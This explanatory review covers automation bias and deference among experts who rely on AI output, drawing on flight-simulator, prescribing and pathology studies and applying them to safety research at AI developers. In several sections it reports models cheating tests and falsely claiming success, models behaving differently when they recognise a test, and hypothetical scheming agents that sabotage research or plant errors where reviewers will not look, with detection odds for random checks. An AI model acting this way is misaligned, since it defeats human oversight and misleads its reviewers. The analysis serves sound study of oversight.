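# Automation bias and deference among expert researchers who rely on AI output

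## What automation bias is and why it matters for AI research staff

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, instead of looking for evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of this tendency, a provision that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls vague.

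The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, summarises studies that found automation bias in aviation and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 participants doing an annotation task with AI help were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

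It is less clear whether skilled researchers and engineers are better protected from automation bias. The answer matters most at the companies that develop AI, where AI systems now write most of the code and run many of the experiments.

### The terms in one example

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer wants to know whether a new model schemes, that is, strategically pursues a hidden objective. She asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to build a test, run it on the model and write up the result. By evening she has working code, several hundred test runs and a two-page analysis concluding that the model never schemed. A second AI system has reviewed the code and raised no warnings. But the agent saved the test in a file named scheming_test.py, and the model could see the file name. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was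 being tested.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use this file name as an example in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that a human researcher would be unlikely to make the mistake, and that reviewers may struggle to spot errors unlike those humans make.

If the researcher now writes "no scheming found" in the model's safety assessment, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong output. If she misses a problem because the reviewing system raised no warning and she never looked through the files, she makes an omission error. She can avoid a commission error by testing the claim in front of her, but to avoid an omission error she has to search where the system has flagged nothing.

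Automation complacency means checking a system less often or less closely than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. A researcher might read every file in her first month with an AI agent, then only one in ten after forty sound analyses. That may be enough for exploratory charts but far too little for a safety assessment. She can be complacent even when the output is correct, because complacency concerns how she checks it.

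Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. The researcher overrelies when she accepts the leaked test. A colleague whom AI output has misled before underrelies when he throws out a sound analysis and spends two days redoing it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is an act, from trust, which is an attitude. A researcher may distrust the agent and still use its result because a deadline is close.

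Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and favour a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from an agent that happened to be right all week has not yet shown appropriate reliance. Telling the difference is harder when the verification cost, the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is correct, is high. Spotting the file name takes a minute for someone who thinks to look, while rerunning the whole test under a neutral name might take a day.

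### Deference and bias

Deference means acting on a system's output without assessing it independently, and it can be the right thing to do. Suppose a researcher has to judge 100 experiments as sound or unsound. Alone, she gets 80 right. A system gets 95 right, and its errors are unrelated to hers. The two will disagree in about 23 cases, and the system will be right in 19 of them. If she cannot tell which 4 are the exceptions, she does best by adopting the system's verdict every time. She will then accept all 5 of its wrong verdicts, including 4 where her own first judgment was correct.

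Philosophers call this reasoning the track-record argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines its strongest form, in which a user should replace her own reasons with a more reliable system's verdict because mixing the two lowers accuracy. Lange rejects full replacement. A good record can lead users to assume that the system has already considered everything they know. AI systems also tend not to show the hesitation or incoherence that reveals a human expert's mistakes. And if the system doesn't explain its verdict, a user who has dropped her own reasons has none left.

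Lange's alternative is to treat the output as one strong reason among others. The user defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider

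In the scheming example, the agent's good record might come from writing code that runs, which is a different skill from designing a test that a model cannot recognise as a test. The researcher may also know that models can behave differently when tested. Either fact is a reason to look closer. But checking whether one of the four situations applies takes some of the effort that deference was meant to save, and Lange concedes that the account is demanding in practice.

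How much checking is warranted also depends on the stakes. Suppose one analysis in 50 is wrong and an hour-long check catches half of the errors. A researcher would then spend an average of 100 hours checking for each error caught, so the check is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would do more harm than losing 100 hours of work. That is probably not the case for an exploratory chart, but it almost certainly is for a decision to release a model. The same unexamined acceptance can therefore be sensible for the chart and biased for the release decision.

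### How studies measure it

Sensible deference and automation bias look the same as long as the system is right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, points out that changing one's mind to match an AI would never do harm if the AI were always correct. For the same reason, Raees and Papangelis warn against relying on simple agreement rates, which don't distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. Experimenters need cases where the system is wrong, and need to know what people would have done without it.

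*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) used a well-controlled version of this design. In a simulated computer system, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each case contained one dangerous prescription. In three cases the system gave no alerts, in three it correctly flagged the danger, and in three it missed the danger and raised a false alarm about a safe drug. The table gives the share of cases in which students made errors.

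| Type of error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The column without alerts shows that students missed almost half of the dangerous prescriptions unaided, so the faulty system accounts for only 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8%. Commission errors rose by 56.9 points. Lyell and colleagues had also told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them against the system's built-in drug reference. That instruction makes the result hard to explain as sensible deference, because the students had a way to find the errors and checking took little effort.

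The same figures show that a system can induce bias and still help. If alerts were right in 95% of cases and students behaved as they did in the experiment, they would miss about 12% of the dangerous prescriptions, compared with 49.1% without alerts. They would wrongly withhold a safe drug in about 8% of cases, slightly more often than without alerts. This calculation assumes that people would check a system that is right 95% of the time as often as they checked this one, but they may well check it less.

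Another common measure is the share of initially correct judgments that wrong advice overturns. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two ratios for the cases in which person and system at first disagree and one of them is right:

- Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ (correct answers kept + correct answers abandoned for wrong advice)
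- Relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to match correct advice ÷ (wrong answers changed to match correct advice + wrong answers kept despite it)

If people start with the right answer and receive wrong AI advice in 100 cases, and switch to the wrong answer in 30 of them, their relative self-reliance is 0.7 and the overturn rate is 30%. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 0 on self-reliance and 1 on AI reliance, while someone who always ignores it scores 1 and 0. Appropriate reliance requires high values on both.

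Published overturn rates need careful reading because studies calculate them from different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The experts reversed 38 initially correct judgments when the AI estimate was wrong, and corrected 29 initially wrong judgments when it was right. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assisted assessments. Many of those assessments gave the experts no opportunity to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, so the rate among those that did must be higher. However, some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks without any AI, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

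These measures fit research work imperfectly. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A researcher who receives a finished analysis usually has no earlier answer to abandon. The measures also assume that each output is either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct. For example, an AI-written analysis might contain correct statistics but use a test that measures the wrong thing.

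### Why AI developers are a special case

Staff at AI developers check systems that help to build and assess later systems. Bowkis and colleagues describe a sequence in which Agent N works with human researchers to assess whether Agent N+1 is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. An error that human reviewers miss at one step can therefore weaken the evidence at the next. A pilot's misplaced trust in an instrument can have terrible consequences, but it does not make the instruments in the next generation of aircraft less reliable.

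A scheming agent could also sabotage the safety research assigned to it, and a reviewer who accepts its work unread would catch neither sabotage nor honest mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues mention sabotage but set it aside because they think honest mistakes alone could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

They give several reasons why such mistakes may be harder to find than those of human colleagues. Developers train models partly on human approval, which tends to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents built from the same model and data may also share blind spots, so the second AI system in the scheming example may have passed the file name for the same reason the first one chose it. Later experiments usually expose a mistake in physics, but in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend,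 an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often reviewers at AI developers miss errors. They cite developers' own figures on model behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, which is rarely impossible, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

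The danger is also smaller where the success of the work does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy. Evaluations fixed in advance determined whether a method worked. The best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. A reviewer's trust in the agents could not have raised their scores. Someone still had to judge whether the evaluations measured the right thing, which is most of the difficulty with a question such as whether a model schemes.

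### What "expert" can mean

Researchers use "expert" to mean at least three things. Domain expertise is skill in the subject of the task. Experience with the tool is familiarity with a particular AI system and the ways it fails. Seniority is rank or years in the profession. Lyell and colleagues recorded the first two separately. In their study, 55.8% of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, while only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing systems. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists for their years in the field, which measures seniority but may not track skill at estimating tumour cells.

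Staff at an AI developer often have domain expertise, experience with the tool, or seniority without having all three. A senior scientist who has designed scheming tests for years may have used the current agent for only a week, while a new engineer may work with the agent all day and know little about test design. Each quality could plausibly affect deference in its own way. Domain expertise should make output easier to verify, because a specialist knows where an analysis is likely to go wrong. Experience with the tool teaches people its typical mistakes, but it also exposes them to a long run of correct output, which may make them check less carefully. Seniority makes it easier to reject a result but may leave less time to read the code behind it.

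Expertise in any of these senses also does not guarantee that a researcher is more reliable than the system. Lange treats expertise as a threshold that a person crosses by knowing far more about a subject than most people do. Epistemic authority, in Lange's account, is a relation between two parties, one of which is in a much better position to know. A researcher can therefore be an expert and still have good reason to defer to a system that outperforms her.

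Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that both naive and expert participants show complacency and automation bias, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Their review predates modern language models, and most research at that time concerned aviation and process control, where experts have usually operated one kind of system for years. Few AI researchers use any model for that long before its successor replaces it.

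## Why people stop checking reliable systems

### The attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency as a problem of divided attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they conclude that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one. Their model works as a loop. Suppose a researcher supervises an AI agent while she writes a paper and debugs a training run:

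1. All three tasks need her attention, but the paper and the debugging make no progress without her, while the agent carries on alone.
2. She shifts her attention to the paper and the debugging, and skims the agent's output.
3. The output is usually right, so skimming it usually has no bad consequence.
4. Because nothing went wrong, skimming seems safe, and next time she gives the output even less attention.

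The loop continues until someone notices a failure. Its strength depends on the researcher's attitude to technology, her workload that week, and how consistently the agent has performed.

Parasuraman and Manzey think that automation bias depends partly on the same attentional processes as complacency. A researcher who checks the evidence may therefore still miss something in it, such as a line in an AI agent's log that contradicts the agent's summary.

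The loop suggests why experts become complacent too and why, as the review also found, simple practice does not remove complacency. Practice with a reliable system mostly adds more rounds in which nothing goes wrong, and an expert with three urgent tasks has to divide her attention just as a beginner does. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion applies to people handling several tasks at once, not to a researcher who sets aside a quiet morning to review one analysis.

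### Bainbridge's ironies

Even someone who pays close attention can be unable to judge what she sees. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include dealing with failures.

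Engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The computer may process more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgment was too poor to make those decisions, it is unclear how the operator would know which ones to accept.

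Watching for rare faults is also hard because attention fades. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operator's skills also fade. People retain knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Handling a failure takes more skill than normal operation, because something unusual has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Her final irony is that the most successful systems,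 which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Part of this argument applies poorly to research, because an operator has to follow a running process, whereas a researcher with a finished analysis can stop, reread it and run her own tests. The argument about skill applies better. An engineer who no longer writes experiment code gets less practice at spotting errors in it, and a new colleague who has always used agents may never have learned how.

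Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. An AI agent could similarly hide a corrupted data file by working around it without reporting it. The results would look normal, so the researcher would have no reason to check the file. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

### Trust and self-confidence

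People do not always hand over control to good automation. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought operators valued their skill, partly because it assured them they could take over when necessary.

The engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes one of the experiments. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

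*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. A fault affected trust for several trials afterwards. Trust alone did not explain when people used the automatic controllers, but a model combining trust, self-confidence in manual control and individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation. People tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In the fourth experiment, participants monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it.

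A researcher may rely on an agent because she has come to trust it, or because she has lost confidence in her own ability, for instance when the work is in an unfamiliar programming language. Experts are usually more confident in their own field, which should make them slower to hand over work but could also make them reject good output.

Lee's participants could see when a pump failed, and their trust fell when it did. Errors in an AI's analysis are often not visible, and if they stay hidden, the researcher's trust in the system keeps slowly rising.

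### Why more automation makes rare failures worse

These problems should grow as a system takes over more of a task. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. More automation brings larger benefits when the system is right and greater harm when it fails.

Wickens measures the degree of automation by how far a system goes through the stages of a task, from gathering information to acting on it, and how much of the work it does at each stage. A aircraft collision aid with little automation displays all nearby traffic. A more automated version shows only the most threatening aircraft, and an even more automated one tells the pilot to climb. In research, a tool that plots data is near the low end of this scale, while an agent that designs an experiment, runs it and writes the conclusion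 is near the top.

Wickens gives several reasons why people cope badly when a highly automated system fails. They may not notice the failure because they have stopped monitoring. They may notice it but not understand it, since people remember the state of a task better when they have performed the actions themselves. Their manual skills may also have declined. People cope worst with the system's first failure because they don't expect it.

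In one experiment, participants steered a simulated robotic arm past hazards. They worked manually, with the help of an orange line that showed the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice with perfect automation, then six trials without a fault. On the seventh trial, the system supplied wrong coordinates that led the arm into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. The autopilot had given the best results on the earlier trials but led to the worst on the seventh. The line had also improved normal performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

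Wickens and co-workers could predict much of this from where people look. In their model, a display attracts more attention if it is conspicuous, if people expect something to happen there and if the information matters to their task. It attracts less if looking at it takes effort. Predicted and observed failures to respond correlated at 0.97, but across only three conditions. Participants did worse than the model predicted, which Wickens attributes to their looking at the display without paying attention to it.

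The evidence is less clear for experts. Wickens also describes experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that gave perfect advice on avoiding conflicts until it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Performance fell on that first failure, though much less for participants who could see the aircraft's vertical positions on an additional display.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied crews of licensed nuclear operators carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance during failures, and it improved their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening in the plant.

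Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the automation in this study never failed. The crews used a computerised procedure system, and the fault was in a plant valve. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also point out that each condition had only eight crews, that the awareness measure focused more on which readings mattered than on what they were, and that operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

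The first objection is the most important for AI research, where the danger is that the agent itself is wrong. The nuclear study gives good reason to doubt that automation always dulls experts, but it does not show that experts would catch errors made by the aid they rely on. Wickens and colleagues found support for the lumberjack effect in their meta-analysis of 18 studies, but they concede that it lacked real operators in complex workplaces and regard whether the effect applies there as an open question.

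### When a check is worth its cost

A simple comparison of expected costs shows when less checking is sensible and when it is complacent. It uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the output contains an error
- d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one
- L is the loss avoided by finding it, measured here in hours of work
- c is the verification cost, also in hours

Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the person pays c, and an error still gets through with probability p × (1 − d), so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is smaller when:

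**p × d × L > c**

Suppose a check takes one hour, finds 60% of errors and saves 40 hours for each error found. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 hours on average, slightly more than the hour it takes. If only 1% are wrong, it saves 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes, so the researcher would save time by skipping it. The break-even error rate is about 4.2%.

By this standard, people should check a system less as it becomes more reliable. But whether a check is worthwhile also depends heavily on the other terms. At an error rate of 1%, an hour-long check is still worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 167 hours, as it easily could in a safety assessment. Very quick checks are almost always worthwhile. A one-minute look at the file names in the scheming example would save as much time as it took even if it exposed a 40-hour error only once in 2,400 attempts.

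The rule also shows when to stop checking. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a first check finds nothing, the probability of an error falls to about 2.1%. A second, independent check of the same quality would then save only half an hour on average, which is less time than it takes.

A similar model suggests that some participants in earlier experiments did monitor too little. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people should look at an automated task in a flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, yet participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. A lower error rate makes checking less valuable, but checking may have remained worthwhile here even when failures were rare, because glancing at a display takes far less time than reading an AI-written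 analysis.

### How volume changes the result

Even when skipping a check is sensible in each case, total errors can rise. For example, a hypothetical team checks all 200 of its weekly code changes, 5% of which contain an error. AI agents then raise output to 1,600 changes a week and reduce the error rate to 1%, but the team can still check only 200, chosen at random. Both before and after, checking finds 60% of the errors in the changes checked.

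| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 200 | 1,600 |
| Share with an error | 5% | 1% |
| Errors made | 10 | 16 |
| Changes checked | 200 | 200 |
| Errors found | 6 | about 1 |
| Errors that pass | 4 | about 15 |

The agents make one-fifth as many errors per change, and the reviewers work as hard as before, but almost four times as many errors get through. For the number of missed errors to stay at four, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.27%, less than one-eighteenth of the starting rate.

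Checking everything would take another 1,400 hours a week and save only 336, by finding about eight more errors. By the rule, even the 200 random checks now take more time than they save. The team may reasonably accept 15 errors in exchange for eight times the output, as long as each error wastes about 40 hours. But if a few of them could disable a safety test or corrupt the next model's training data, the average loss is a poor guide, and the team should use its 200 checks on the changes that could do the most damage.

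### What expertise changes

Expertise affects every term in the rule. A specialist should find more errors (higher d) in less time (lower c). If she finds 80% of errors in half an hour, her break-even error rate is 1.6%, compared with 4.2% for the reviewer above. A newcomer to the subject who finds 30% in two hours would break even at 16.7%. A specialist may also be better at judging how serious an error would be, which helps her estimate L.

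But an expert's time is usually worth more. If an hour of the specialist's time costs twice as much as an ordinary hour, her half-hour check costs as much as the original check, and her break-even rate rises to 3.1%.

A long good record also lowers an expert's estimate of the error rate, p, sometimes below its true value. Suppose the true rate is 4%. A check is worth 1.28 hours to the specialist and takes the equivalent of one hour, so she should make it. If a good record has persuaded her that the rate is 1%, she will value the check at 0.32 hours and skip it. Her calculation is correct, but the wrong estimate has made her complacent.

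A run of AI analyses with no visible errors is easy to misread. If 5% of analyses are wrong and every error soon comes to light, the chance of 40 analyses in a row with no visible problem is about 13%. If only one error in ten comes to light without a check, the chance is about 82%, so a researcher who doesn't check would usually see a spotless record despite the 5% error rate. The less she checks, the more her estimate of the agent's reliability depends on errors that happen to come to light on their own.

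A specialist may also lose expertise as she uses the system, as Bainbridge argued. If she stops doing the work herself, she will find fewer errors and take longer over each check. Checking then becomes less worthwhile, so she has a reason to do less of it, and if she does, she loses more practice. This loop could occur even if she had plenty of time and attention.

The theory therefore predicts that experts will find more errors than novices when both examine the same output carefully, but not that experts will choose to examine output more often. Their skill and self-confidence make them more likely to check, but this can be offset by the value of their time and the system's long record of good output. Experts could do much better than novices in an experiment where everyone is told to check, but lose that advantage when people decide for themselves.

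### Where the rule fails

The rule treats each output separately, but errors from one AI system may be correlated. Suppose that in one week out of every hundred, an agent misreads a data format and gets all 100 of that week's analyses wrong. The long-run error rate is 1%, so a check is worth 0.24 hours under the rule. But finding the error once would let the researcher correct all 100 analyses and avoid a loss of 4,000 hours, so the first check of the week is worth 24 hours.

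A few checks each week would be well worth the time in this case, if the reviewer can recognise the error. A second AI system that misses the same error would not help. The researcher might also take agreement among 100 analyses as confirmation, even though they all repeat the same mistake.

Errors that look plausible cause a different problem, because they reduce d without the reviewer noticing. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis writes that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves will usually fail unless they understand it first. But a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has passed its automated tests while mistakenly believing that she understands it. Spinellis cites psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday mechanisms, and suggests that the same may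 be true of algorithms and software design.

Spinellis also argues that reviewers can often catch a colleague's slip because they think differently from the colleague, but that language models produce probable text, which looks correct even when it is wrong. Training on human approval could add to this effect. The essay presents no measurements of its own, so the size of the drop in d is unknown.

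If d does fall, applying the rule mechanically leads to bad decisions. Suppose reading the code finds only 20% of errors. At an error rate of 5%, an hour of reading is worth 0.4 hours, so by the rule the researcher would skip it. But another method may still find the errors. If she can rerun the experiment from scratch in 90 minutes and catch 90% of errors, that check is worth 1.8 hours and she should do it. To compare the available checks, she needs to know how few errors reading finds.

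The rule assumes that p is the same wherever people look, so it fails most seriously if a system places errors deliberately. A scheming agent that could predict which changes people check would put its errors in the others. In the example with 1,600 changes, a team that always checked the same 200 kinds of change might find none of the errors, however skilled its reviewers were.

Random selection makes this harder. If the team checks one change in eight at random and finds 60% of the errors in the changes it checks, it has a 7.5% chance of finding each planted error. An agent that planted ten would have about a 54% chance of being caught at least once. This estimate assumes that planted errors are no harder to spot than ordinary ones, but an agent trying to avoid detection would have reason to make them harder to spot. Still, finding one planted error could lead the team to distrust everything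 else the agent had produced, so finding it would be worth far more than the 40 hours assumed for an honest mistake.

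## Flight simulation experiments with students and professional pilots

Flight simulators gave psychologists a good way to test these ideas, because an experimenter can decide exactly when the automation fails and record whether anyone notices. The best-known experiments date from the 1990s. Several used students, so only part of this evidence concerns experts.

### Failures that people stop noticing

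*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency leads people to miss failures. Forty participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch.

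The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. Some of them had a consistently unreliable routine, so consistency itself seems to have mattered, not only a good record.

When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, which fits the attention model. Complacency appeared after only 20 minutes, so it does not depend on years of habit.

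### Students with and without an aid

In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people working with automation to people working without it, a baseline that is missing when a study compares only two kinds of automation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 undergraduates completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a map for waypoints, and pressed a button whenever one of four gauges entered a red zone.

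Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. There were 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
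|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Events missed out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed out of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The first two rows have different scoring standards. Students had to give the correct response to an ordinary event, but any response to one of the six unannounced events counted as noticing it. This is probably why students without the aid appear to do so much better on those six events than on the other 88.

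On average, the aid prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about six. If the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented, students would have been better off without the aid, even though they scored higher overall with it.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though they could have caught the error by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate. Telling people how often a system fails may therefore do little on its own to prevent this.

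Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors. Distrust may have made them more careful, but students who checked the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes and rated it lower.

The participants were beginners with ten minutes of practice, working for course credit. People who had spent years reading such gauges, and whose lives depended on them, might behave differently.

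### Airline pilots and the false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

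In the most striking result, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after the warning system gave a false warning that it was on fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

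The pilots knew the correct rule and had just heard a reminder of it, so ignorance cannot explain why they shut down the engine. Caution is a better explanation. An aircraft with four engines can fly on three, but a real fire could destroy it, so a pilot might sensibly act first and investigate later. However, the pilots judged that shutting down was the less safe choice, though they had time to think when they answered. Aviation Today suggests another possibility, that a pilot may suspect he has failed to keep up with events before he suspects a computer fault.

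Some pilots would presumably make mistakes about engines without any automation, and an earlier experiment by Mosier and others, published in 1992, allows a rough estimate of how many. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist, so the automated checklist seems to have tripled the error rate.

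### What the pilots remembered

When the pilots in the 1998 study described how they made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were not there. For example, a pilot might recall another sign of fire when the warning message was the only one.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence but follow the system anyway. A pilot who never looked at the other fire indicators would show the weak form, while one who saw that they were normal and still believed the message would show the strong form. If pilots misremember what they saw, researchers cannot reliably tell from interviews which form occurred.

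Putting the contrary evidence where people will see it should help prevent errors from weak bias, but it would do much less for people who see that evidence and discount it.

The false memories also cast doubt on experts' accounts of their own checking. A researcher who accepts an AI agent's analysis might sincerely recall looking at the raw data even if she didn't, because she normally does. A log of which files she opened would be better evidence than her memory.

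### Flying experience and missed events

The 1998 study also presented pilots with events that the automation did not flag. A pilot might make an omission error by failing to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter reading did not match the flight plan.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, more experienced pilots in the study were more susceptible to omission errors than less experienced ones. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments against the idea that expertise protects people. It also fits the theory that people learn to monitor less after a long run of good performance.

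A pilot with thousands of hours usually has more domain expertise, more experience with cockpit automation and greater seniority than a newer colleague. Skill at flying might have reduced errors while familiarity with the automation increased them more. Experienced pilots are also usually older and may have trained on different aircraft. Researchers cannot randomly assign pilots to long or short careers, so comparing experienced pilots with newer ones cannot separate these explanations.

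Even the less experienced participants were professionals, so the result does not show that experts miss more than novices. The responses to the fire warning cannot show how experience affects errors either, because virtually everyone made that error and so more and less experienced participants could hardly differ.

The pilots and students faced events with different stakes, so the pilots' higher error rate does not show that they are more biased. Virtually all the pilots obeyed the false fire warning, but they were responding to an apparent emergency in which doing nothing could have been disastrous. The students followed 65% of the wrong instructions they received, which concerned six minor events involving gauges and waypoints.

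Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors, although assigning accountability had no significant effect.

### Whether a second person helps

Airliners carry two pilots, and research groups ask a second person to review important work. In both cases, one person may notice what the other misses.

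Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared students working alone with students working in pairs, and also compared kinds of training. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays and also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

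Pairs and individuals were equally likely to make each kind of error. Across the whole experiment, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). If the two students in a pair had erred independently at these rates, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time and followed the same wrong instruction about 29% of the time, so adding a second student gave far less protection than an independent check would have.

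One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Working with an automated aid may have a similar effect. In the earlier study of 80 students, those who felt the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

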